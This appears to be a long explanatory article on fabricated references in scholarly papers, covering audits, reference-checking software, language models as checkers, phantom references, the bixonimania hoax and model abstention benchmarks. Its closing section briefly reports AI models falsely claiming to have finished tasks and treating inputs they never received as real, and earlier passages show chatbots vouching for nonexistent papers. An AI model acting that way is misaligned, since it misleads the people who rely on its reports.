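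Changes in what PubMed Central indexes, such as adding many journals with weak checks, could also raise the rate. Zhao and colleagues excluded preprints from their PubMed Central sample for a similar reason, but their regression adjusts only for the journals that papers cite, not for those that publish them. Authors can also copy a false reference from somewhere else. Sakai and colleagues point out that Google Scholar and reference managers sometimes contain false entries, so they advise against penalising authors because of a fabricated reference alone.

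Both audits show the steepest rise from mid-2024, which broadly fits AI use. Topaz and colleagues attribute the delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 to publication, which takes 100 to 200 days from submission. But that would put the rise in mid-2023, a year too early, and it doesn't explain why preprints, which appear within days, show the same delay. Zhao and colleagues suggest that the rise followed the arrival of AI search and research assistants, which include references in their answers. Authors had used chatbots to polish their prose since early 2023, but many may have started asking AI for sources only when these tools became available.

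## An audit that mistook its own errors for fabrication

To count fabricated references, an audit must distinguish works that don't exist from works its software failed to find. *The 17% Gap* (İlter, 2026) reported in January 2026 that 17.0% of the citations in 50 recent survey papers on AI could not be traced. Ten months later, after a question from a reader, İlter withdrew the figure in a second version, which found 13 fabricated references among 9,012, or 0.14%.

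The program behind the first version extracted text from PDFs, picked out DOIs and arXiv identifiers, and tried to resolve them. If that failed, it searched Crossref and Semantic Scholar for the title and scored the closest result:

similarity = 100 × (1 − edits ÷ length of the longer title)

An edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. The program accepted citations that scored at least 85, labeled those between 50 and 85 "sloppy", and labeled those below 50 "phantom". It labeled 939 of the 5,514 citations phantom.

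The results in the first version gave reason to doubt its headline. The first version blamed faulty text extraction for 78.5% of the phantoms and described them as real papers, yet counted them as citations that lead nowhere. It classed only 48 citations, less than 1% of the total, as pure hallucinations.

### Four errors in the first version

The DOI search captured too much text. A DOI starts with "10.", a publisher's number and a slash, and the publisher chooses the rest. The program accepted any run of letters, digits and common punctuation after the slash, so usually only a space would end the match, and PDF extraction often loses spaces. In one case the DOI was 10.1145/3544548.3581340, but the program tried to resolve 10.1145/3544548.3581340.URLhttps and the characters that followed. The lookup failed, so the program recorded the identifier as hallucinated. Of the 154 phantoms with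 a failed DOI, 116 had extra text at the end and 33 had lost their last characters.

The program also extracted no references from 16 of the 50 papers. Those papers contain 3,079 references, a third of the total. Three of the 16 papers contain nine of the 13 fabricated references, so the first version never examined most of the fabrications in its sample.

The dates were wrong too. İlter had described a flat trend over 16 months as an "equilibrium of decay", but all 50 papers had been submitted within about four and a half months. Finally, the figures for individual papers mixed two stages of the analysis. The highest rate, 58.8%, was calculated before a reclassification step, and the overall rate, 17.0%, after it. The archived rates also included the 16 empty papers as papers with no phantoms.

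The first version also argued that its estimate of 17.0% was probably too low. It assumed that 30% of the citations it could not classify were also phantoms, which raised the estimate to 26.7%. It then projected that the share of verifiable citations would halve in 3.7 generations of surveys. With a rate of 0.14%, the same formula gives about 480 generations.

For the second version, İlter traced each of the 939 phantoms back to the papers' source files:

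| What the "phantoms" were | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real works that the new program verified | 652 | 69% |
| Text with no matching reference, probably pieces of tables, captions and broken lines | 208 | 22% |
| Works with a metadata error, web pages and similar sources, or references the program could not check | 42 | 4% |
| References that İlter reviewed by hand, none of them fabricated | 37 | 4% |

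None of the 13 fabricated references was among the 939, so the first version's precision and recall were both zero.

### The corrected procedure

The second version works from LaTeX files, the source text from which authors produce their PDFs. In these files the spaces and identifiers are still intact. Each reference then goes through these steps:

1. Resolve the DOI, if there is one, and compare the registered title with the cited title. A score of 85 or more verifies the reference. A score below 50 marks an identifier mismatch, and the search continues.
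2. Do the same with any arXiv identifier. The program compares the cited title with both the first and the latest title of the preprint, because authors sometimes rename their papers.
3. Search Crossref and OpenAlex for the title. If the title matches but the DOI failed or led elsewhere, record a metadata error.
4. Sort what remains into identifier mismatches, grey literature (here web pages, software and datasets), partial matches, references not checked and references not found.
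5. Search again for doubtful cases and compare their authors with those of the closest real work.
6. Decide by hand. İlter gave verdicts on 326 references.

"Not checked" means that a lookup failed, for example because a service refused the query. "Not found" means that the searches ran and returned nothing. A program that treats the two as the same will report more fabrication whenever a database is busy.

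The new figure also has weaknesses. İlter made 280 of the 326 verdicts without a separate search, relying on the record the program had found and general knowledge of the literature, and nobody else checked any of the verdicts. With only 13 cases, the usual 95% interval runs from 0.08% to 0.25%, and it should be wider because the cases cluster in a few papers. As outlined, the algorithm also accepts a reference once its title matches closely. It might therefore accept a real title with invented authors, the most common kind of fabrication that Denny and colleagues found, without comparing the authors.

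The audit also found 41 real works with a faulty identifier. In 30 of them, the identifier belonged to a different work, so misassigned identifiers were more than twice as common as fabricated references. Two of the other faults came from the publisher ACM, whose website displays some unregistered identifiers in the form of DOIs.

### References made from real parts

Nine of the 13 fabricated references were chimeric. Each combined a real contribution, such as the ContrastiveMix method or the work of Schramowski and colleagues on a "moral direction", with authors, a title, a venue and an identifier that didn't belong together. Every part was plausible for the subject. The acronym and the venue existed, and the DOI had the right publisher's prefix.

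Simple checks fail on such references for several reasons. Five of the nine had titles so altered that a search no longer led to the real work, and two passed as variants of a real title. Only two were in the group with a similar title but different authors, and only four of the 67 references in that group were fabricated.

Two of the nine had the correct arXiv identifier of the work they distorted. A program that tests only whether an identifier resolves would accept both. Comparing titles helps, but a slightly altered title can still pass a similarity test. "Greening of the Earth and its causes" is five edits away from the real title, which ends in "drivers" and has 37 characters, so it scores 100 × (1 − 5/37), or 86, which is above the threshold of 85.

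The first automatic pass of the corrected audit flagged 49 references, of which five were fabricated, so its precision was 10%. Its recall was 38%, or five of the 13 known fabrications. The true recall is probably lower, because the 13 include only the fabrications that İlter eventually found. Denny and colleagues similarly checked 464 candidates by hand and found that 30 of them, or 6%, were fabricated. Many of the others had a wrong author list only because somebody had left out a name.

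Even a wrong author doesn't prove that a language model wrote the reference. One survey credited a 2023 *Nature* feature by Stokel-Walker and Van Noorden to "Jo, A." The feature's illustrator is Pawel Jońca, so İlter suspects that software took the wrong name from the web page and cut it off at the accented letter. İlter counted this as altered metadata. He did the same with a reference to a paper on fault diagnosis in power grids, which had the correct arXiv identifier but a different title and different initials. A stricter auditor could reasonably have called that reference fabricated.

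The chimeric references look like the output of a language model, but some of the same errors could come from an author working from memory or from badly entered data in a reference manager. In two papers, the evidence for a common source is stronger because the same invented co-authors appear in different references, which is unlikely if each error was a separate human mistake.

### What a 1% false-alarm rate does

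At İlter's rate, 10,000 references contain 14 fabricated ones. Suppose a checker catches all 14 and wrongly flags only 1% of genuine references:

| | Fabricated | Genuine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 14 | 100 | 114 |
| Passed | 0 | 9,886 | 9,886 |
| Total | 14 | 9,986 | 10,000 |

Only 12% of the checker's flags are correct, although its error rate is very low by most standards. It already catches every fabrication, so better detection can't raise that share. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would raise it to 58%.

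The surveys in İlter's sample have 180 references on average. If errors are independent, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag at least one reference in 84% of surveys whose references are all genuine, so a conference that rejected every flagged survey would reject most of these.

A checker's precision will look much better when it is measured on papers already under suspicion. Stringhini and Blackburn, in *Is This the Real Life?*, describe Hallucinator, a free program that they built and used while chairing two computer science conferences. They tested it on the NeurIPS papers in which GPTZero had reported 100 fabricated references. It flagged 172 of 2,649 references, and they confirmed 107 as fabricated, including 36 that GPTZero had not reported. Its precision was 62% in this set, where 4% of the references were fabricated, and it wrongly flagged 2.6% of the genuine ones. If only 14 in 10,000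 references were fabricated, the same error rate would give a precision of about 5%.

About half of its 65 false alarms came from misreading the PDF, for instance by treating a journal's name as part of the title. The same kind of fault misled İlter's first program. Another 23 came from author lists that differed for reasons other than fabrication. A citation of a chapter may name the book's editor, and a company report may appear under the company's name or its employees' names. In eight of these cases, databases such as Crossref had returned no authors. The last ten were for real works, such as old papers and datasets, that the program could not find.

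### Five programs on the same references

The July 2026 test by Badalova and Mayr covered RefChecker, which Russinovich and colleagues built, and four other programs. It used 104 references, 33 of them faulty, from three documents. In the table below, DBLP is an index of computer science papers, and the ACL Anthology is an archive of papers on language processing. The percentages are calculated from the published counts.

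| Program | What it searches | Faulty references caught | Sound references flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | Semantic Scholar, OpenAlex, Crossref, DBLP and ACL Anthology, then the web | 97% | 51% | 47% |
| CheckIfExist | Crossref, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex | 94% | 48% | 48% |
| Hallucinator | Nine or more sources, including PubMed, arXiv and DBLP | 88% | 39% | 51% |
| HalRef | Semantic Scholar, Crossref, DBLP and OpenAlex | 73% | 75% | 31% |
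| HalluCiteChecker | Offline copies of the ACL Anthology, arXiv and DBLP | 55% | 28% | 47% |

Flagging references at random would have given a precision of 32%, so HalRef did no better than chance in this test. This may be because HalRef is designed for papers in the format of one group of conferences. HalluCiteChecker raised the fewest false alarms, but if 14 in every 10,000 references were fabricated, it would still flag about 2,800 genuine references for every eight fabricated ones it caught.

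Three documents are a small sample, and 26 of the 33 faulty references came from one of them. The test also counted wrong venues and outdated publication details as faults, which Russinovich and colleagues exclude from their counts. Still, Hallucinator wrongly flagged 39% of sound references here, compared with 2.6% in its developers' test. Its developers had tuned it on computer science papers, so its accuracy may well depend on the layout and subject of the documents. An editor should try a program on a sample of the journal's own papers before relying on any published rate.

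The way a program combines databases also matters. CheckIfExist (Abbonato, 2026) queries Crossref first and turns to the other two databases if the match is poor. It then treats an author as confirmed only if all three databases list the name. According to the published outline, any other author goes on a list of "potential fabricated authors". If one database has no record of a real paper, all of that paper's authors therefore go on the list. The working code may handle this better, but the rule would help explain why CheckIfExist flagged nearly half of the sound references.

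Suppose that each of three databases lacks 5% of real papers, independently of the others. A program that flags a reference when any of the three lacks it will flag 14% of real papers, while a program that flags a reference only when all three lack it will flag about 0.01%. The improvement is smaller in practice because a journal missing from Crossref is more likely to be missing from other databases too.

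These gaps are concentrated in certain kinds of publications. Abbonato lists preprints, regional journals and older publications as weak points of Crossref. Stringhini and Blackburn had trouble with technical reports and with law and the social sciences, where some publishers' papers appear in none of the sources they could query automatically. ICLR (2026) reports that its checker had a "significant false positive rate", for example when authors had translated a foreign title into English. At least three people reviewed every paper it flagged. Without such review, a historian who cites books and Portuguese journals would face far more accusations than a computer scientist who cites conference papers.

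### Language models as checkers

Ali and Elawady (2026), in *Zero-Cost Detection of Fabricated Citations*, propose that examiners of computing dissertations use an ordinary chatbot in place of special software. Their method has three stages:

1. Existence: the chatbot looks up each DOI or link and searches for the title in Crossref, DBLP, arXiv, PubMed or Google Scholar.
2. Metadata: for references that exist, it compares the authors, year, venue, volume and pages with the record, and reports each field separately.
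3. Support: for a few important citations, the examiner or the chatbot reads the cited passage and decides whether it supports the claim.

In October 2026 they reported a pilot of the first two stages on 100 citations from student dissertations. They had planted ten nonexistent references and ten with corrupted metadata. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged all ten nonexistent references, and Gemini Flash 3.5 flagged nine, missing one whose title closely resembled a real paper's. Claude also caught several of the references with corrupted metadata.

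Catching all ten planted references is encouraging, but ten is a very small sample. A larger problem is that Ali and Elawady don't report how many of the 80 genuine citations the chatbots flagged. A chatbot that flagged every reference would also have caught all ten planted ones. They do recommend that an examiner review each flagged reference before rejecting it.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) measured false alarms as well as detection. Its main test set has 1,119 references, mostly from machine learning, and more than half contain planted or real errors. Some of the models tested answered from memory, and others were allowed up to five database lookups per reference. The last column below applies the models' rates to 10,000 references, 14 of them fabricated.

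| Checker | Faulty references caught | Genuine references flagged | Precision at 14 per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOI lookup alone | 22% | 4% | 0.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, from memory | 48% | 5% | 1.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.7, from memory | 91% | 15% | 0.8% |
| GPT-5.1, from memory | 84% | 41% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 97% | 48% | 0.3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 for doubtful cases | 99% | 4% | 3.6% |

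Newer models may do better. A venue that also wants to catch wrong identifiers and altered titles would have more real errors to find (about 64 per 10,000 in İlter's sample), so its precision would be higher than in the last column.

With database access, GPT-5.1 caught more errors but was no less likely to flag genuine references. Lookups more than tripled Claude Sonnet 4.6's false-alarm rate. Kim and colleagues found that the models tended to flag a reference as soon as one database returned nothing, as under the any-of-three rule. They recommend flagging a reference only if several sources lack it or a record contradicts it, and having a person check other doubtful cases.

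The combination in the last row follows this approach. A conventional program settles the clear cases, and the language model handles only the uncertain ones. Because the researchers developed the program alongside the test, they treat its score as an upper limit.

Models that check references from memory also tend to flag real papers as fabricated when those papers weren't in their training data. GPT-5.1's false-alarm rate rose from 41% to 76% on references to papers from 2024 and 2025.

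The ranking of checkers depends on what counts as a fabrication. Kim and colleagues' combined system does better than the conventional program alone if citing a real paper with the wrong venue counts as an error worth flagging, but worse if flagging it counts as a false accusation.

### Real papers that don't support the claim

A reference to a real paper can still mislead if the paper doesn't say what it is cited for. Baethge and Jergas (2025), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of quotation inaccuracy in medicine*, combined 46 studies that compared about 32,000 claims with the sources cited for them. They found that 16.9% of the claims were wrong in some way and 8.0% were seriously wrong.

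One minor error was writing "42 patients" when the source described 42 abscesses in 40 patients. A more serious one was making a firm statement about memory in Korsakoff's syndrome and citing sources that never mention the condition. Some of the studies also count citing a review for another paper's finding as an error.

The claims date from 1984 to 2022, so chatbots had almost nothing to do with them, and the error rate did not change over that time. Baethge and Jergas' 2015 review had put the total at about 25%. The new figure is lower because their method now allows for authors citing the same source several times. When they applied the new method to the old studies, they got 17.0%.

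Serious errors of this kind appear to be more than 50 times as common as the fabricated references in İlter's sample. The comparison is rough because the error figure counts claims in medicine, while the fabrication figure counts references in AI surveys.

*How Are Citations Wrong?* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models can find unsupported claims. The researchers gave eight models 1,453 sentences, each with the passage that should support it. About a third of the sentences were correct. The models had to label each sentence as correct or as one of nine types of error, and were scored with F1, which is high only when precision and recall are both high.

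The models scored between 92 and 97 out of 100 at telling correct claims from incorrect ones with extended reasoning switched on. They scored much lower, between 47 and 60, at naming the type of error. They did poorly on claims that apply a finding too broadly, such as extending a result about Twitter to all social media, and on claims that the passage only partly supports. They also sometimes corrected a wrong name or a garbled technical term in their reasoning and then judged the corrected sentence.

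The high scores probably overstate how well this would work on a real manuscript. Researchers wrote most of the errors on purpose, and nearly half of the incorrect sentences came with a passage that contained no support at all, which was the easiest type to spot. The models were also given the right passage, whereas an editor would first have to obtain the paper and find the passage.

The base rate is less of a problem here. If 8% of claims are seriously wrong, and a checker catches 95% of them and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, about 62% of its flags would be correct. Getting the full text and finding the relevant passage takes far more work than looking up a title, so Ali and Elawady advise examiners to check only a sample, starting with the citations behind a dissertation's central claims.

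## How a reference to nothing gathers citations

By October 2017, nearly 400 papers in the Web of Science, a large citation index, had cited "The art of writing a scientific article" by Van der Geer, Hanraads and Lupton. The article does not exist. The publisher Elsevier included the reference in its instructions for authors to show the correct format. The case shows how far a fabricated reference can spread through carelessness, without chatbots.

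Harzing and Kroonenberg (2017) explain how they traced it in *The mystery of the phantom reference*. Pieter Kroonenberg, a retired professor of statistics, noticed the sample reference because it seemed to name a former colleague, John van de Geer. He searched for the article but found only reasons to doubt that it existed. The one journal with a similar name began in 2002, two years after the article's supposed date. The reference also gave volume 163, although journals in that field usually publish one volume a year.

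Anne-Wil Harzing, a management professor who also studies citations, looked at the papers that cited the false reference. Nearly 90% were conference papers, and almost two thirds of those appeared in Procedia, Elsevier's series of conference proceedings. She picked the 20 citing papers with the most citations of their own and could open 12. It came first in six of the reference lists and last in three, as if the authors had left it there by accident.

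A conference website had a template for authors in the form of a complete paper, with sample text in every section and the Van der Geer reference at the end. Some authors had apparently replaced everything else and forgotten that reference. Two of the 12 papers also kept the sample references for a book and a book chapter.

The template doesn't explain why eight of the 12 papers cited the reference in support of unrelated statements. Harzing suspects that numbered references are partly to blame, perhaps together with a bug in typesetting software. Numbering alone could cause the error if an author left the template's sample at the top of the list, above their own sources. The sample would become number 1, so a "[1]" after a sentence about semiconductors would cite Van der Geer instead of the intended source. Every other number would also be off by one, which would be easy to check. Harzing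 (2019), in *The phantom reference strikes again*, found eight more journal articles that cited the reference for unrelated statements, and in six of them it was number 1.

By then the total had passed 500. Retraction Watch's *The "phantom reference"* reports that several citing authors blamed a mistake, and that one got the publisher to agree to a correction.

Fewer than 0.5% of the nearly 85,000 papers published in the Procedia series contain the reference, but even that small share produced hundreds of citations. Most authors probably took the reference from a template rather than from one another. A chatbot that gives many users the same invented reference could spread it in the same way, and the citation count would not show that the citations had a single source.

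### Estimating copying from repeated misprints

References also spread from one paper's list to another's. Simkin and Roychowdhury (2011), in *Theory of citing*, describe a method they first published in the early 2000s, which uses misprints to estimate how often this happens. If two papers give the same wrong page number, one author probably copied it from the other, or both copied it from a third.

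A 1973 physics paper by Kosterlitz and Thouless had 4,301 citations by late 2002, and 196 of them contained a misprint in the volume, page or year. There were only 45 different misprints, and one wrong page number appeared 78 times.

Each of the 45 distinct misprints started with one author, and the other 151 were copies, an average of 3.4 per misprint. Simkin and Roychowdhury assume that authors copy correct references just as often. There would then be 3.4 copies for every reference that an author took from the original paper, so 1 in 4.4 references, or 23%, would come directly from it. This equals the number of distinct misprints, D, divided by the total number of misprints, T.

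The simple ratio ignores people who make a new misprint while copying. The corrected formula is:

R = (D/T) × (N − T)/(N − D)

R is the share of citing authors who took the reference from the original, and N is the number of citations. For the 1973 paper, R = (45/196) × (4,105/4,256), or 0.22, so authors copied about 78% of the citations. For twelve famous physics papers, the formula gives values of R from 11% to 58%. Simkin and Roychowdhury ran simulations to account for the limited number of citations and estimated that 70% to 90% of citations are copied.

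In the model behind the formula, each new author finds the reference in a randomly chosen paper that already cites it. The author then either consults the original, with probability R, or copies the reference as it stands. A new misprint is equally likely in both cases. A new author is 50 times as likely to come across a misprint that is already in 50 papers as one in a single paper, so a few misprints become very common and most stay rare.

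Critics have raised several objections, which Simkin and Roychowdhury, in *Stochastic modeling of citation slips*, try to answer with data:

- Some authors repeat their own misprint in later papers. Allowing for this raises the simple estimate of R from 23% to 29%.
- Some misprints are more likely than others, so two authors might make the same one independently. But chance would explain the 78 identical page numbers only if about 40% of all misprints took that form, which is very unlikely.
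- The citation database adds errors of its own. Of 88 misprinted references that they looked up in the citing papers, 16 were correct in print.

The most important objection is that copying a reference doesn't prove that an author hasn't read the paper. Someone may read it and then copy the details from another list to save time. Simkin and Roychowdhury concede that they can't rule this out, though they think it is uncommon. Their paper, *Read before you cite!*, nevertheless states that only about 20% of citers read the original, a figure people still quote. It counts anyone who consulted the original or a trusted database as a "reader", so an author who imports a record into a reference manager without opening the paper is a reader. Reference managers are now common, so figures from 2002 are a poor guide to how often authors copy misprints today, and an even poorer guide to how much they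 read.

The twelve papers are also unusually famous, and a physicist may cite a standard result without needing to look it up. For a paper with only ten citations, the model predicts that about four of the ten citing authors consulted the original, because the first few had little or no earlier citation to copy.

An earlier study by Robert Broadus found much less copying. Of 148 papers that cited both a well-known book and an article whose title the book had misquoted, 23% repeated the book's error. Simkin and Roychowdhury reply that many of the other authors may have copied from somewhere else, which is possible but hard to verify.

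Even at the lower rate, copying could keep a fabricated reference in circulation. An author who looks for the original will find nothing and should drop the reference. But with R at 0.22, only about one in five authors who come across it would look, and the rest would copy the reference and pass it on.

### What a citation index does with an unmatched reference

A citation index collects papers, extracts their reference lists, matches each reference to a record and counts the matches. *Why Ghost References Still Haunt Us in 2025* (Tay, 2025) explains what happens when no record exists for a reference.

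Google Scholar may create an entry from the reference itself, with "[CITATION]" in front of the title. The entry has no abstract and usually no link, because Google Scholar has never found the work, but it has its own citation count. Many of these entries are for real works, such as print-only books and Tay's own blog posts. Tay suspects that Google Scholar creates an entry only after several papers cite the same thing, in which case a fabricated reference would have to appear in several papers before it got one.

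OpenAlex and Semantic Scholar appear to show only references they can match to a known work. The Web of Science and Scopus, another commercial index, list unmatched references in a separate search that few people use. Harzing used that search to find the papers citing Van der Geer.

An index that leaves out unmatched references may still attach a fabricated one to a real paper with a similar title if its matching is too loose. The real paper then gains a false citation, and the fabrication becomes harder to find. Library systems can also turn a fabricated reference into what looks like a catalogue record, with an option to request the nonexistent paper from another library.

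Tay's main example is a fabricated reference with 43 citations in Google Scholar. Its supposed authors, Williamson and Piattoeva, have published on related subjects, but the paper does not exist. Some of the citing papers are dated 2019 and 2021, before ChatGPT, so Tay thinks a person may have made the original mistake, for instance by merging two real papers into one.

The dates are weak evidence, however. As Tay notes, the citing papers come from very poor sources, and their dates could be wrong. A 2019 paper might also have garbled the title of a real article, and Google Scholar might later have grouped that reference with a similar one that a chatbot invented. Comparing the reference as printed in each of the 43 papers would help show whether they all cite the same thing.

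Tay also asked the free version of ChatGPT, then running GPT-5.2 Instant, to find the paper. It answered that the paper existed, but the journal web page it gave as its source only cited the same false reference. The paid version, which reasons for longer, sometimes found a Bluesky post exposing the reference as fake and answered correctly, but its answer changed with the wording of the question.

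This was an informal test of one reference on models that OpenAI has since replaced, so it can't show how common the error is. But the error is easy to make, because a search for a title also returns the reference lists of papers that cite it. If the work does not exist, those lists may be the only results, and each new citing paper adds another.

Zhao and colleagues measured the share of references that match no real publication but that Google Scholar already lists because other papers cite them. This share has risen steeply since 2024 in all four repositories they audited. Their audit accepts a title as real if Google Scholar shows that several papers have cited it, so it stops counting a fabricated reference once enough papers cite it.

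The increase doesn't prove that authors are copying fabricated references from one another. Two authors may have received the same invented title from a chatbot, just as different models generate the same nonexistent package names. Some of the entries may be real works that the databases have missed.

### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg, invented a disease to see whether chatbots would present it as real. The disease, bixonimania, supposedly turns the eyelids pink after too much blue light from screens. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, her team published two blog posts and two preprints about it in early 2024. That April, Microsoft's Copilot called bixonimania "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", and Google's Gemini attributed it to blue light.

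Some of these answers responded to questions that already included the name bixonimania. Osmanovic Thunström also tried giving the chatbots only the symptoms, she says in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. They first suggested conjunctivitis and allergies, and suggested bixonimania only after she had ruled those out and mentioned spending a lot of time in front of a screen.

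Anyone who read the preprints could have seen they were a hoax. The second, *Bixonimania* (2024), describes a trial on "made-up individuals" and thanks the "Professor Sideshow Bob Foundation for its work in advanced trickery". It defines blue light as 500 to 700 nanometres, a range that is mostly green, yellow and red. Its first author's name, Izgubljenovic, is part of a joke that translates as "lying loser". Three of its nine references have "bixonimania" in their titles, and two of those are dated 2023, before the team had published anything about the disease. The hoax therefore included fabricated references, which a citation index could turn into entries.

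In November 2024 the journal *Cureus* published *Clinical and Dermoscopic Evaluation of Periorbital Melanosis and Its Psychological Impact* (Banchhor, Gupta and Mahendra, 2024), a study of 250 patients with dark circles around the eyes. The paper calls bixonimania "an emerging form" of the condition and cites the second preprint. The journal retracted the paper in March 2026. The preprint server withdrew the preprint by "Izgubljenovic, Thurberg and Deep" the following month, almost two years after posting it.

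People invented bixonimania and chatbots repeated what they had written, although it is often told as a story about hallucination. The preprint cited in *Cureus* existed and its link worked, so the reference was not fabricated in the usual sense, and a check that looks up every reference would have passed it. Only reading the preprint would have revealed the problem. Nobody has shown whether the three dermatologists found it through a chatbot or an ordinary search. Its title mentions blue light and dark circles, so a keyword search on their subject could easily have returned it.

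The experiment was designed to show how text gets into training data, but the April answers probably came from live web searches, because a few weeks is very little time to add a new page to a training set, train a model on it and release the model. A made-up word is an unusually easy case for a hoaxer, because every page that mentions it comes from the hoax. False claims about a well-known disease would appear alongside thousands of accurate pages.

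Osmanovic Thunström believes that the *Cureus* citation made chatbots treat the disease as more credible. This may be true, but testing it would require asking chatbots the same questions before and after the paper appeared, and she does not report doing so.

### A false term in training data

Scanning electron microscopy is a standard way to take detailed pictures of very small objects, but "vegetative electron microscopy" is not a real technique. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that a Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a paper in 2022, and that a colleague, Alexander Magazinov, then found it in several other papers, mostly by authors from Iran.

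The phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" has two possible origins. Magazinov found a 1959 article, printed in two columns, in which "vegetative" appears directly across from "electron microscopy". Software that reads straight across the page would join them. The phrase could also be a translation error, because the Farsi words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot.

The translation error probably explains the early Iranian papers better. In *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri (2025) trace the phrase to papers from 2017 and 2019, before OpenAI released GPT-3. When another publisher, MDPI, corrected one of the later papers, it changed "vegetative" to "scanning", the word that the misplaced dot would have altered.

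Snoswell and colleagues also tested whether language models had learned the phrase. They gave each model part of the text from the original papers and checked how it continued. GPT-3 consistently produced "vegetative electron microscopy", while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. The phrase also appeared in the output of GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The researchers compared what is known about the models' training data and concluded that the most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages.

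This is good evidence that a false term can pass from the web into a model, but much weaker evidence that models then put the term into new papers. The prompts contained wording from papers where the phrase occurs, which makes a memorised continuation far more likely. A researcher who asks a chatbot to describe a microscope image doesn't supply that wording. By April 2025 Google Scholar listed 22 papers with the phrase, and nobody has traced any of them to a chatbot. Authors could also have copied the phrase from earlier papers or made the same translation error.

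Publishers can also make a false term look legitimate. When the phrase appeared in one of its journals, Elsevier at first defended it as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the sample was cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier later issued a correction.

### How much of the loop is proven

Zhao and Tay both warn of a feedback loop in which fabricated references enter papers, the papers enter the web and training data, and chatbots pass the references on to more authors. The evidence is much stronger for some steps than for others.

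| Step | Best evidence | What is still unknown |
|---|---|---|
| A chatbot's invented reference reaches a published paper | Authors' own accounts | How many fabricated references start this way |
| Other authors cite it | The Elsevier sample and repeated misprints, both older than chatbots | How often authors copy references that a chatbot invented |
| Google Scholar gives it an entry | Tay's example and the growth that Zhao's team measured | How many of these entries are fabrications |
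| A chatbot finds a citing page and confirms the reference | Tay's test | How often this happens with current models |
| An author cites the reference because of that answer | None | Whether any published reference came about this way |
| A later model learns the reference in training and repeats it | None for references; the microscopy phrase is the closest case | Whether it happens at all |

Zhao and colleagues state the last step as a fact, writing that "tomorrow's models will learn today's hallucinations", but they did not measure it. Tay doubts it, because a false reference makes up such a tiny part of the training data.

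Both could be partly right. The tests on ontology codes showed that models seldom learn identifiers that are rare in print, so they probably won't learn a fabricated reference that appears in only one paper. But the Van der Geer reference is in more than 500 papers as well as Elsevier's instructions, and many models can probably reproduce it. The danger would come mainly from fabricated references that have already spread widely without anyone noticing.

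If a new model outputs a fabricated reference that has already been published, it may have learned the reference from its training data or invented it independently. Models trained on similar literature tend to combine the same prominent authors with the same sort of title.

A fair test would compare two versions of a model, one trained before a set of fabricated references appeared in print and one trained afterwards. It would also need a control set of similar, unpublished references. With openly available models, researchers could measure the probability that each version assigns to every reference without web search. If the newer version assigned higher probabilities than the older one to the published fabrications but not to the controls, training on false references would be the likely cause. Tay knew of no study that had tested the idea.

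## What stops an invented identifier

Correcting a fabricated identifier at its source doesn't correct the copies in other papers and databases, so safeguards are more useful the earlier they act. The earliest safeguard is for the model to leave out an identifier it would otherwise invent. Software can then check or limit the model's output, pipelines can block unchecked identifiers, and journals can screen manuscripts before publishing them.

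### Models that decline to answer

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test that penalises guessing. Models answer difficult factual questions from memory. A correct answer earns a point, a wrong one loses a point, and declining to answer scores zero, with the net score scaled from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the test, reported in November that even the best models scored only slightly above zero, which means they gave almost as many wrong answers as correct ones.

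Scores have risen a great deal since. An earlier ranking by Artificial Analysis gave GPT-5.5 a score of 20, and a later one by Artificial Analysis gave Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 43. Claude Fable 5.2 now leads with 67, according to Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*. Subtracting the net score from the share of correct answers gives the share of wrong ones:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Withheld or only partly right |
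|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 37% | 6% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 67% | 24% | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 12% | 9% |

In October 2026 the company removed questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so results from before and after the change are not strictly comparable.

Fable 5.2 makes half as many errors as Fable 5.1, mainly because it answers more questions correctly. It is hardly more likely to decline when it can't answer correctly. It didn't give a fully correct answer to 21% of questions, and in more than half of those cases it gave a wrong one (12% of all questions).

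Google's Gemini 4 is far more cautious. When two of its versions did not give a correct answer, they gave a wrong one only 4% of the time. Neither is among the top three, so their net scores are at most 64. That means they answered at most about two thirds of the questions correctly, and withheld or only partly answered roughly a third or more. A low rate of wrong answers doesn't show knowledge either. In the earlier ranking that included Fable 5.1, a tiny model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, 1%, presumably because it declined to answer almost every question.

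If nothing checks the answers, Gemini 4's gaps are better for a database than Fable 5.2's errors. If software looks up every identifier and checks that its label matches, it will reject most of the errors, and Fable 5.2 will leave less work for the curators because it answers more questions.

The scoring is also lenient by the standards of a database. If a wrong answer loses *k* points, guessing raises the expected score whenever the chance of being right exceeds k/(k + 1). With a one-point penalty, a model should guess whenever it is more than 50% sure. The penalty would have to be 19 points to raise that threshold to 95%.

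The questions cover business, law, health, science, the humanities and software engineering. They do not test accession numbers or ontology codes, which appear in print much less often than most facts, so the error rate on identifiers could be considerably higher.

Developers' own tests show that newer models don't always abstain more often. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards, abstains less often than Mythos 5 on factual questions. It gave more correct answers and more wrong ones, and its net score was about the same. It was also less likely than previous models to "hallucinate inputs" (treat material it never received as if it were there) or to claim falsely that it had finished a task. Those two faults are closer than a wrong quiz answer to what went wrong with Tang's volcano plot.

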